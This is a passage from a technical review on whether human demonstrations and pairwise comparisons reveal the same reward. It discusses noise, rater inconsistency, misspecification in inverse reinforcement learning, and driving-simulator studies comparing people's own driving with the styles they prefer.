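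Noise can produce part of this pattern. Dividing the probabilities by four divides the difference in expected utility by four. With the same β, log-odds of 1 become 0.25, and the share choosing the safer option falls from 73% to 56%. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore counts a result as evidence of the pattern only if the share crosses one half. The paper proves that noise alone does not cause this crossing under the standard models of noisy choice, though some of these models need extra assumptions. An earlier survey found evidence of the pattern in 78% of 143 experiments. Under the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse.

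Even a crossing isn't conclusive if error rates depend on what the person prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer the fast clip but give the wrong answer 30% of the time, because fast clips are hard to follow. The other 40% prefer the slow clip and are wrong 5% of the time. The fast clip then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the answers, although most people prefer it. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) allow for such unequal error rates in *TEMAP2.R* and show that estimating them requires each person to answer each question at least twice.

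*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) treats differences within one block of questions as errors, but allows real preferences to change between blocks. Agreement after three days was 68%, and the remaining disagreement may therefore include changes of mind as well as mistakes.

### When inconsistency has a direction

Errors can also lean in one direction, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do in the human feedback used to train language models. Some of its evidence comes from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. A few of the requests ask for nearly the same thing in different words.

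| What both requests ask for | People whose two ratings differ by over 30 points | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the two pairs. On the first pair, the changes in their ratings nearly cancelled out, as noise would. On the second, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that shift. However, one researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

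The paper's best-known result is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of requests. Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, computed the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, and divided it by the variance of random sets of the same number of that person's ratings. A ratio near one means that the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

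The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests. These counts, from the paper's appendix, add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

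The ratio can also be high for people who are perfectly consistent. A rater who gives 100 to the worst of five requests in every theme and 0 to the rest would have a ratio above one, even if they gave identical ratings on a retest. Another rater, who gives 100 to everything in three themes out of five and 0 to everything else, would have a ratio of zero. The first rater's average is 20 and the second's is 60. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore reflect whether people judge requests by severity or by topic.

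Random answering could also contribute, because it pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale. We could check this by looking at harmless and harmful requests separately, since random answering would raise the ratings of harmless requests and lower those of harmful ones, while leniency would lower both.

Exact repeats give clearer evidence that some answers reflect no preference. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. But they selected the cases for their inconsistency, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

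In a cross-source check, directional inconsistency is a conflict within one source. If rewording a question changes a driver's answers, some of the gap between the answers and the driving may come from the wording. Before comparing the two, we can measure this effect by repeating some comparisons with new wording and with the clips on opposite sides.

### What response times add

Response times can help to separate a weak preference from a strong one that someone reports carelessly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility. The probability of choosing that option is

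P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2b in place of β. Choices alone determine only the product bv. The average decision time is (b/v) tanh(bv), which depends on b and v separately.

For example, two people might each choose the fast clip 73% of the time. If one has b = 1 and v = 0.5, and the other has b = 2 and v = 0.25, their average decision times are 0.9 and 3.7 units. The slower person's preference is half as strong, but they wait for more evidence before choosing.

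Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate a group's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of the individual estimates, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 when they used choices alone. This modest gain reduces the angle from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The method assumes everyone has the same b, so it could mistake a cautious person for an indifferent one. Response times are also harder to interpret when the options are long texts, because they include reading time, and a continuous activity like driving has no single response time.

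Combining response times with repeats requires weaker assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 people choose between 18 pairs of gambles 11 times each. They infer that a person prefers A to B if, at every possible time limit, the person would have chosen A at least as often as B, and more often at some limit. This inference doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. The condition revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and the reversals between certain and risky payments remained. When the condition fails, we can draw no conclusion, so the method can confirm a conflict but can't rule one out. In contrast, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* found no systematic preference of this kind among 900 people who stated values for the gambles.

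Other signs of hesitation may also be useful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who switched back and forth between two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, while rereading was more common among those who agreed.

### When the sources mix different people

Many datasets take demonstrations from one group of people and comparisons from another. Suppose commuters prefer driving fast in 80% of situations and sightseers in 30%, and each group has the same preferences when driving as when comparing clips.

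| Group | Prefers fast | Share of demonstrators | Share of labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Sightseers | 30% | 20% | 80% |

People favour fast in 70% of the demonstrations (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%) but in only 40% of the comparisons. As with the pooled choices between gambles, neither group shows this reversal on its own, but here it arises because the groups supplied different proportions of the demonstrations and comparisons. If we weighted the groups equally in both sources, each share would be 55%.

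Using the same people for both sources does not always solve the problem, because a reward fitted to the whole group may not describe anyone in it. Suppose half of all drivers keep a distance of 20 metres and half keep 40, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own distance. If they choose between 20 and 30 metres, half pick each. The same happens with 30 against 40 and 20 against 40, so a single reward fitted to the comparisons gives all three distances the same score. It predicts that a third of drives will be at 30 metres, although nobody keeps that distance.

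Asking the same person the same question more than once can distinguish noise from differences in taste. When answers split evenly, a person's repeated answers agree half the time if the split comes from noise, and nearly always if it comes from different tastes. But this works only if the dataset records who gave each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that without that information, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same choice shares.

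### Collecting data that can settle the question

The same people should supply both demonstrations and comparisons, in matched situations. In a driving study, the clips each person compares should show the traffic they will meet in the simulator and manoeuvres they could make there. Half the participants should drive first and half should compare clips first, so that practice and fatigue do not affect only one kind of data.

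Each participant should also repeat some tasks in both modes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separating repeats of a comparison by at least 20 other questions, placing them in different sessions where possible, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to measure an individual's noise precisely. With 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 82%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about robot behaviour, has every participant answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice, so their consistency can be compared directly. If those 20 were easier than the rest, though, they would understate the noise in the other scenarios.

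The number of choices needed for each contrast depends on how far the share is from one half. We need about 35 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that a share of 73% is above one half, and about 540 for a share of 56%. Testing a few contrasts on which people have strong preferences is therefore better than spreading the same effort over many near-ties.

For example, 40 people could each face six contrasts twice in each of two sessions, both as drives and as comparisons. Each person would make 24 drives and 24 comparisons, so each mode would have 160 choices per contrast and 480 within-session repeats in total. If e is 0.1, 480 repeats would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.02, or somewhat less precisely if people differ in how noisy they are.

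The repeats also let us see conflicts within individuals. Suppose that errors are independent, e is 0.1 in both modes, and each person has a single preference. Within one session, the chance that someone drives fast both times but chooses the slow clip both times is 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.8%, whichever speed they prefer. Among 40 people, we would expect 0.3 such cases for each contrast. If six people did this on a contrast chosen in advance, ordinary noise would be a very unlikely explanation.

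## Could the fault lie in the model rather than the person?

If six people out of 40 drive fast both times and choose the slow clip both times, noise is an unlikely explanation, but each of them may still have only one reward. The model may be wrong about the options they had, how far ahead they plan, what they notice or how they judge a clip. Before we call a failed prediction a systematic conflict, we need to rule out misspecification, a mismatch between how the model assumes people choose and how they actually choose.

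### Different rewards can fit the same data

Suppose a driver can get to work by a direct road with a reward of −3, or by a bypass whose two legs have a reward of −1 each. Adding 5 to the first leg's reward and subtracting 5 from the second's leaves the bypass total at −2, so both reward functions predict the same drives, and no number of drives can distinguish them. But the new function gives a clip of the first leg a reward of 4 and a clip of the second leg −6. If the driver is indifferent between these clips, as the original function implies, the new function scores −5 nats per comparison with β_C = 1, while guessing scores −0.69. The check would therefore wrongly show a severe conflict between the drives and the comparisons.

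This change is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor, γ, is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 5 where the two legs meet and zero elsewhere. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except at the two ends.

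*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined even when the data are unlimited, the model is correct and β is known.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes, and the reward of anything out of reach |
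| Comparisons of clips with any start and length | Only the reward of impossible events |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the reward of anything out of reach |

Demonstrations don't determine how reward is divided among outcomes, because a driver has to act before knowing the outcome. Suppose a shortcut is clear half the time and jammed half the time. Rewards of 4 when it is clear and −2 when it is jammed give the same expected reward as 1 in both cases, so both pairs of rewards predict the same drives. But only the first pair predicts that the driver will prefer a clip of the clear road to a clip of the jammed one.

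If all the clips have the same length, comparisons determine less about the reward than the table suggests. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that adding a constant to the reward for every step then has no effect on the predicted answers. But it can reverse the predicted behaviour. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1, for example, changes the best plan from arriving quickly to never arriving. Including clips of different lengths can determine the constant.

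An ordinary feature can also act as shaping. Every drive from home to work makes the same total progress towards work, so the drives give no information about the weight on progress. Five-second clips do differ in progress, so a reward with an arbitrary value for this weight could fail to predict comparisons between them. Averaging over the posterior reduces this problem, because the posterior for the weight is as wide as its prior.

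To test for this problem, we can compare complete trips with the same start and end, where shaping cancels. We can also fit Φ to the training comparisons, keep the rest of the demonstration-based reward fixed, and score the result on held-out comparisons. If it predicts them well, one reward function fits both sources. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) identically only if they differ by shaping, redistribution among outcomes and positive scaling, so any other difference affects which behaviour the reward favours.

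### The two sources may cover different situations

Suppose we record someone driving on a road where traffic keeps every car between 90 and 110 km/h. The driver doesn't care about speed within that range, so the fitted weight on speed is close to zero. The comparisons include clips of cars at 130 km/h, a speed the driver strongly dislikes. The demonstration-based reward predicts a 50/50 choice between 110 and 130, but the driver picks 110 nearly every time.

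Averaging over the posterior doesn't reveal this problem. With plenty of drives, the posterior for the weight is narrow, because in the model speed has the same effect at 130 as at 100. We can find the problem by scoring comparisons inside and outside the recorded range separately. If the reward mispredicts comparisons only outside that range, we should collect drives on an open road before concluding that the demonstrations and comparisons conflict.

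The same gap arises when good drivers avoid some situations. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator's trajectories put almost no constraint on the reward in unvisited states, except that it can't make those states worth visiting. A careful driver who never skids tells us little about whether a long skid is worse than a short one, although the clips used for comparisons might include both.

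### People may not judge a clip by its total reward

The comparison formula assumes people add up the reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a counterexample with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape is the only bad event in either clip, but most people would probably prefer the second.

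The paper's alternative model uses the clip's regret, its shortfall from the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of each action is certain,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the reward that an ideal driver could still collect from that point. The values below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward during clip | V(end) | Regret |
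|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With β_C = 1, the total-reward model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will almost always choose the second.

Other models use different values for the end of the clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), viewers add the value they believe the final state has, so a false belief about what happens next can look like an unusual preference. *SP3O* (2026) assumes viewers understand where the behaviour they are watching leads, which requires less knowledge than recognising ideal behaviour.

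We can test whether the judging rule is at fault by choosing clips for which regret and total reward predict the same answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that V(start) cancels when both clips begin in the same state. The two rules then agree if both clips also run to the end of the task and every action has only one possible outcome. If a disagreement appears with short clips but disappears with these complete ones, it probably comes from the judging rule.

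If a check passes from comparisons to drives but fails in the other direction, we should suspect the judging rule. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when a learner treats regret-based answers as if they reflected total reward. When outcomes are certain, the negative regret of one step is r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the true reward r after potential shaping with Φ = V and γ = 1. A sufficiently flexible learner would therefore recover a shaped version of the true reward, which would predict the drives correctly if the clips also determined the constant per step. The reward learned from the drives could still fail to predict the comparisons between clips.

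### The better option may have been unavailable or unknown

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

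Suppose a driver's rewards are 2 for a quiet back road, 1 for the motorway and 0 for the high street, but the driver doesn't know about the back road. If β = 1 for both demonstrations and comparisons, comparisons of clips recover the right rewards.

| Route | Predicted with all three routes | Predicted without the back road | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 67% | – | 0% |
| Motorway | 24% | 73% | 73% |
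| High street | 9% | 27% | 27% |

With all three routes in the choice set, the score is −1.68 nats per drive, worse than the −1.10 from guessing. Removing the back road raises the score to −0.58, the best possible for these drives. Under the exponential formula, the odds of choosing the motorway over the high street are 2.7 to 1 whether or not the back road is included, so we can safely restrict the test to routes we know the driver considered. A more direct test is to show the driver the back road and then record more drives.

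Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds and measured how much true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set. The median loss was zero for every type of error. The largest average loss, 2.06, occurred when the robot's set included a better option that the person lacked and also omitted some of the person's options. When it omitted none of the person's options, the average loss was 0.23. In the worst cases, the person chose the least bad of several poor options, but that option was the worst in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

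They suggest erring towards a large choice set. That reduces the risk of the worst case, but it would not help the peanut shopper, whose choice set was smaller than the robot assumed. They also point out that a choice outside the assumed set proves that the set is wrong. So if any driver takes a route missing from our list, we have a reason to fix the list before interpreting the scores.

People can also be wrong about an option they do consider. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Recording what people knew when they set out would help us avoid this error.

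### Limited skill and foresight

A person may know which option is better and still fail to carry it out. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they crashed where they meant to land would infer the wrong location for the pad, but the same people could easily choose the better of two recorded landings.

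If a lack of skill explains a disagreement, the disagreement should shrink when the task becomes easier. Suppose someone prefers clips with a 30-metre following distance but keeps 22 metres on the road. We could give them a cruise control that holds any distance they select. If they choose 30 metres, poor control of the car is a likely explanation, but if they choose 22, we can rule that out.

Limited foresight can reverse a preference. Suppose overtaking gains a driver 1 unit of reward now but loses them 3 when the lane closes ten seconds later. A driver who plans only five seconds ahead counts only the gain and overtakes 73% of the time. When the same driver compares clips that include the closure, overtaking totals −2, and they choose it only 12% of the time. We can test this explanation by moving the closure to three seconds after the overtaking point. The driver should then overtake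 about 12% of the time on the road too.

Steinhardt and Evans simulate a similar case where a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes good planning with random errors assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. A model that also allows the person to give extra weight to immediate effort never does. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that knowing the type of error matters a great deal for inferring rewards. Wrongly assuming good planning with random errors hurt inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did.

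*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows planning depth to vary with the situation. The researchers fitted AIRL, a standard reward-learning method, to recordings of 52 people in a road-crossing game and 47 in a highway-overtaking game. They then fitted a version that combines planners that look different distances ahead but share the same reward. On held-out episodes, accuracy at predicting people's actions rose from 55% to 65% in the first game and from 63% to 72% in the second.

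The learned rewards changed much less than you might expect from these gains. The table shows the average correlation between rewards learned from the same people by different methods, and by separate training runs of the same method.

| Rewards compared | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method and varying-depth method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs of the varying-depth method | 0.80 | 0.87 |
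| Two runs of the standard method | 0.84–0.85 | 0.83 |

Some of the disagreement behind the 0.75 correlation between methods comes from random variation in training, since two runs of the same method on the same data correlate at only 0.80 to 0.85. Dividing the correlation between methods by the geometric mean of the two correlations between runs roughly corrects for this variation, giving about 0.91 for road crossing and 1.0 for the highway.

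The same baseline is useful when we compare rewards learned from demonstrations and comparisons. If both come from neural networks, we should train each network several times and check whether rewards from different sources correlate less than rewards from different training runs on the same source. Kim and colleagues had no comparison data, so their study doesn't show how large that difference would be.

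They also found that actions can be a poor guide to immediate reward. In the road-crossing game, both methods assigned a higher reward to "up" than to doing nothing in all ten types of situation they examined, but in six of them participants chose to do nothing more often than they chose "up". Better prediction doesn't prove that the reward is right either. A model that imitated the participants' actions without learning any reward was more accurate than both methods, at 69% and 79%.

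### Features missing from the model

Suppose a driver's reward has a weight of 1 on speed and −2 on vibration, and each unit of speed in their car adds 0.8 units of vibration. If the learned reward has no feature for vibration, the weight on speed learned from the drives is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The comparison clips play on a screen that doesn't vibrate, so the weight learned from them is 1. The driver seems to dislike speed on the road and like it in clips, but their actual reward, which includes vibration, explains both results.

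As with the hidden styling in the simulated car purchases, more data of the same kind would only make the wrong weight look more certain. We need to break the link between speed and vibration, for instance by recording the driver in a smoother car. If the weight on speed then rises from −0.6 towards 1, vibration was probably responsible for the negative weight. When we don't know which feature is missing, we can look for conditions where the predictions fail, such as rough roads, and ask drivers why they slowed down.

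Even then, several explanations may fit. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person might believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. Only the last explanation requires adding a new feature to the reward.

### How much damage can a small error do?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so we need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that it can. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For the standard models of noisy demonstrations, they show that:

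- using the wrong β does not change the ranking of policies
- with any error in the discount factor, however small, we cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5
- the same is true of any error in the assumed effects of actions, such as how far a car slides on ice
- if the behaviour itself can differ slightly from the model's prediction, we cannot guarantee any distance below 1

The result about the discount factor comes from potential shaping, which cancels only if the learner uses the right γ. Suppose the driver's γ is 0.98 but the learner assumes 0.99. If each of the bypass's two legs has a reward of −1, the discounted total is −1.98 for the driver and −1.99 for the learner, a negligible difference. But if the legs have rewards of 99 and −100, the total is 1 for the driver and 0 for the learner. The bypass is then better than a direct road worth 0.5 under the driver's discount factor, but worse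 under the learner's.

If the errors are small, this reversal requires huge rewards that almost cancel out. A reward with a few weights on features like speed and following distance usually can't produce them. Comparisons between clips would also reveal them, because anyone with such rewards would overwhelmingly prefer a clip of the first leg to one of the second. Checking demonstrations against comparisons can therefore detect errors that demonstrations alone would miss.

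The result about small changes in behaviour relies on rewards that barely affect what people do. If a driver goes fast on 50.5% of trips, an error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. The same error would not reverse it for a driver who goes fast on 73% of trips. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions can be enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

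Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case result, but they find that under another assumption the error stays under control. The assumption is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average Kullback-Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

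For example, if c = 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. In the paper's experiments with grid worlds and the spacecraft game, including the data from the ten people, the learned reward became more accurate as the model of behaviour improved.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The unknown reward in the spacecraft game was a single number, the pad's horizontal position, which left little room for the reversals that Skalse and Abate describe. Hong and colleagues improved the model by mixing in the policy they had fitted to the participants, whereas researchers usually have to guess which bias to add. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes a unique best-fitting reward and that the condition on curvature may not hold in practice.

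In a cross-source check, we can measure the sensitivity by repeating the analysis with several plausible discount factors, planning depths and assumptions about the effects of actions. If the conflict disappears under one of them, we need an experiment to decide between the explanations. This is worth doing even with simple rewards. In the lane-closure example, planning five seconds ahead instead of ten reversed the predicted choice without any huge rewards, though that difference in planning is not a tiny error.

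### An order of elimination

It makes sense to start with explanations that we can test on existing data and leave those that need new experiments until later:

1. Confirm that each reward predicts held-out data from its own source.
2. Keep only situations that both sources cover, and score them again.
3. Keep only complete trips with the same start and end and predictable outcomes. This removes the effects of shaping and of judging clips by regret.
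4. Find out which options people had and knew about, and correct the choice set.
5. Make the task easier and bring consequences closer, to test skill and foresight.
6. Look for missing features, and vary the most likely ones independently of the rest.

Each restriction also removes data, so after each step we should check whether the estimated gap has shrunk or only its uncertainty has grown. The search for missing features comes last because it could continue indefinitely. If a gap remains after all six steps, systematic conflict is the best remaining explanation, although a feature nobody has thought of could still be the cause.

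Having the program learn people's biases along with their reward is no substitute for these steps, because a flexible enough bias model can explain away any conflict. If the drives imply a weight of 1 on speed and the comparisons imply −1, a "driving bias" of +2 reconciles them, and a separate bias for every feature would reconcile any two sets of weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a program learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data, and favours simple combinations, some of the solutions it can reach are useless. For example, a person who reliably picks the best option under one reward behaves exactly like someone who reliably picks the worst option under the opposite reward.

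A proposed repair must therefore predict data that we did not use to choose or fit it. Suppose we explain the lane-closure conflict by a planning depth of five seconds, estimated from closures ten seconds after the overtaking point. This repair predicts that the conflict will disappear on new drives where the closure is only three seconds after that point. If the driver still overtakes 73% of the time, the repair has failed. A free "overtaking bias" would fit the original drives just as well, but if limited foresight were the true cause, it would wrongly predict frequent overtaking at three seconds.

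## What happens when people are tested both ways?

None of the driving, robotics and health studies below runs the cross-source check in both directions with real people. Several driving studies come close by having people rate a car that copies their own driving. The robotics studies use both kinds of evidence but don't test one against the other. Health economists come closest. They run the check in one direction, fitting a choice model to people's answers about hypothetical treatments and using it to predict what the same people actually did.

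### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations, which the car handled in four styles: the student's own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. They rated every style in each situation on a seven-point scale, for everyday use and for similarity to their own driving.

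The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their own driving from its jitter and badly timed braking, so the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble, and changed the scenery and the other cars.

Basu and colleagues gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging standardised measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. The styles that the students rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation, so the other six must have given their own style the top or joint-top rating in every situation. Ignoring ties, someone choosing at random would do that once in 256 attempts, which suggests that some students' driving did predict their ratings.

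The effect also varied between situations (p = .010). It was significant in only two of the four, and in the first it was reversed. The table gives the scores of the two reference cars. A higher score means more defensive driving, and the average student scores about zero.

| Situation | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows, forcing a lane change | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Same, with a fast car approaching in the next lane | −0.89 | 1.33 |
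| Left turn after a stop light | −1.82 | 0.77 |
| Right turn on a green light | −1.49 | 0.72 |

In the first situation, even the "defensive" car was more aggressive than the average student. A student who chose it would usually seem to want more aggressive driving than their own, even if they would have preferred a more cautious car than any on offer. The variation between situations may therefore come partly from which styles were offered. Random choice doesn't explain the overall result, because random picks would have averaged about −0.15, slightly more aggressive than the students' own driving.

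The sample is small. The t-test uses about 60 preferences and treats them as independent, although each student contributed about four. All the students were between 18 and 31. The simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the car brake or turn.

The students mostly preferred the style they believed was theirs. In each situation, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they had judged most like their own, and the defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they believed was theirs correlated at .86. But 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style, and the score of the style they believed was theirs correlated at only .40 with the score of their actual style. One student said the car "gave a lot of room" while it was replaying that student's own drive.

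The .86 may arise because people want a car to drive as they think they drive, or because they enjoy a ride and then assume the style is their own. The students gave both ratings after the same rides, so the study can't distinguish these explanations. Asking people to describe their driving in detail before the rides would help.

The study by Basu and colleagues comes close to a cross-source check, but they did not fit a reward. A reward learned from the drives would have given each style a probability of coming first. Suppose it gave the student's own style 70% and each of the others 10%. Its log score would beat guessing only if students chose their own style more than 47% of the time. If it gave their own style 40% and each of the others 20%, that threshold would fall to 32%. The same ratings could therefore pass or fail the check depending on β, so the check also needs a score with β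 refitted.

### Drivers and passengers

Even if that check clearly failed, the cause might be the students' change of role rather than a conflict between their words and their actions. They drove in one session and were passengers in the other, and drivers and passengers may want different things. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control.

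If that is the explanation, a single reward with a feature for whether the person is in control could produce both the drives and the ratings. For example, an extra metre of following distance might be worth 1 unit to a driver and 2 to a passenger. If the model left out this feature, the rewards learned from the drives and the ratings would disagree, as they did when it left out vibration.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a similar test in a simulator with a moving platform. Thirty-two participants finished, and ten others dropped out with motion sickness. Participants first steered along a rural road while the car controlled its own speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The car then drove them along the road in four styles, each in clear weather and in rain. One style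 replayed the participant's own steering. The other three used settings from an earlier study of real drivers: a passive style that moved away from oncoming trucks, a style that kept to the centre of the lane, and a sporty style that cut curves. The table gives average ratings out of ten.

| Style | Satisfaction | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Lane centre | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.0 | 7.1 |
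| Sporty | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Participants rated the passive style significantly higher than their own on both scales. Only 18% clearly recognised their replay, while 59% noticed a partial resemblance and 23% noticed none. Haselberger and colleagues call earlier research inconclusive because some studies found that people prefer their own style and others found the opposite.

A replay is a harsh test of a demonstration because it repeats every mistake, and half of the participants had never used a driving simulator. A reward fitted to several drives would treat random wobble as noise, so a car that optimised this reward would steer more smoothly than the person did. Someone could therefore dislike their replay but like a car trained on their reward. The ratings of the lane-centre style fit this explanation. Participants rated this style significantly more reliable than their own steering, even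 though it did not move over for oncoming trucks.

Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, studied whether people know how they drive. They compared six scores from a driving-style questionnaire with 180 measurements of how each of 62 people drove on real roads. Of the 1,080 correlations, 31 were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 11. The strongest, 0.47, was between describing oneself as a risky driver and varying one's acceleration. The questionnaire did not predict well how people took curves. The weak link that Basu and colleagues found between real and perceived style therefore also appears outside the simulator. This study collected no preferences between styles, so it doesn't test the shared-reward assumption.

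Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained a neural network to imitate each driver, which avoided replaying people's mistakes. They first trained it on 30 people, then had it learn the styles of 24 new drivers on a simulated highway. It matched the drivers' average speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81%. The 24 drivers then rode with the imitation of their own driving, and with versions the researchers had made more cautious or more aggressive.

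More than a quarter of the drivers preferred the cautious version to the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People can therefore want a car to drive either more cautiously or more aggressively than they do, and an average over the group could hide these differences.

Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. Self-described fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one, which contradicts some earlier research. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it draws many correlations from only 24 people.

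This design is closer to a cross-source check than a replay is, because people judged driving that a model had generated from their demonstrations. But the model imitated behaviour without learning a reward, and it did not assign probabilities to the ratings. Nobody tested whether the ratings could predict driving.

Collecting demonstrations and comparisons from people in the same role can help separate a change of role from a change of preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. Its 43 participants used an assistance system that controlled the car's speed on a simulated rural road, and they could override it with the pedals or a lever. These corrections are a kind of demonstration, but they show how someone wants an automated car to behave rather than how that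 person drives when in full control.

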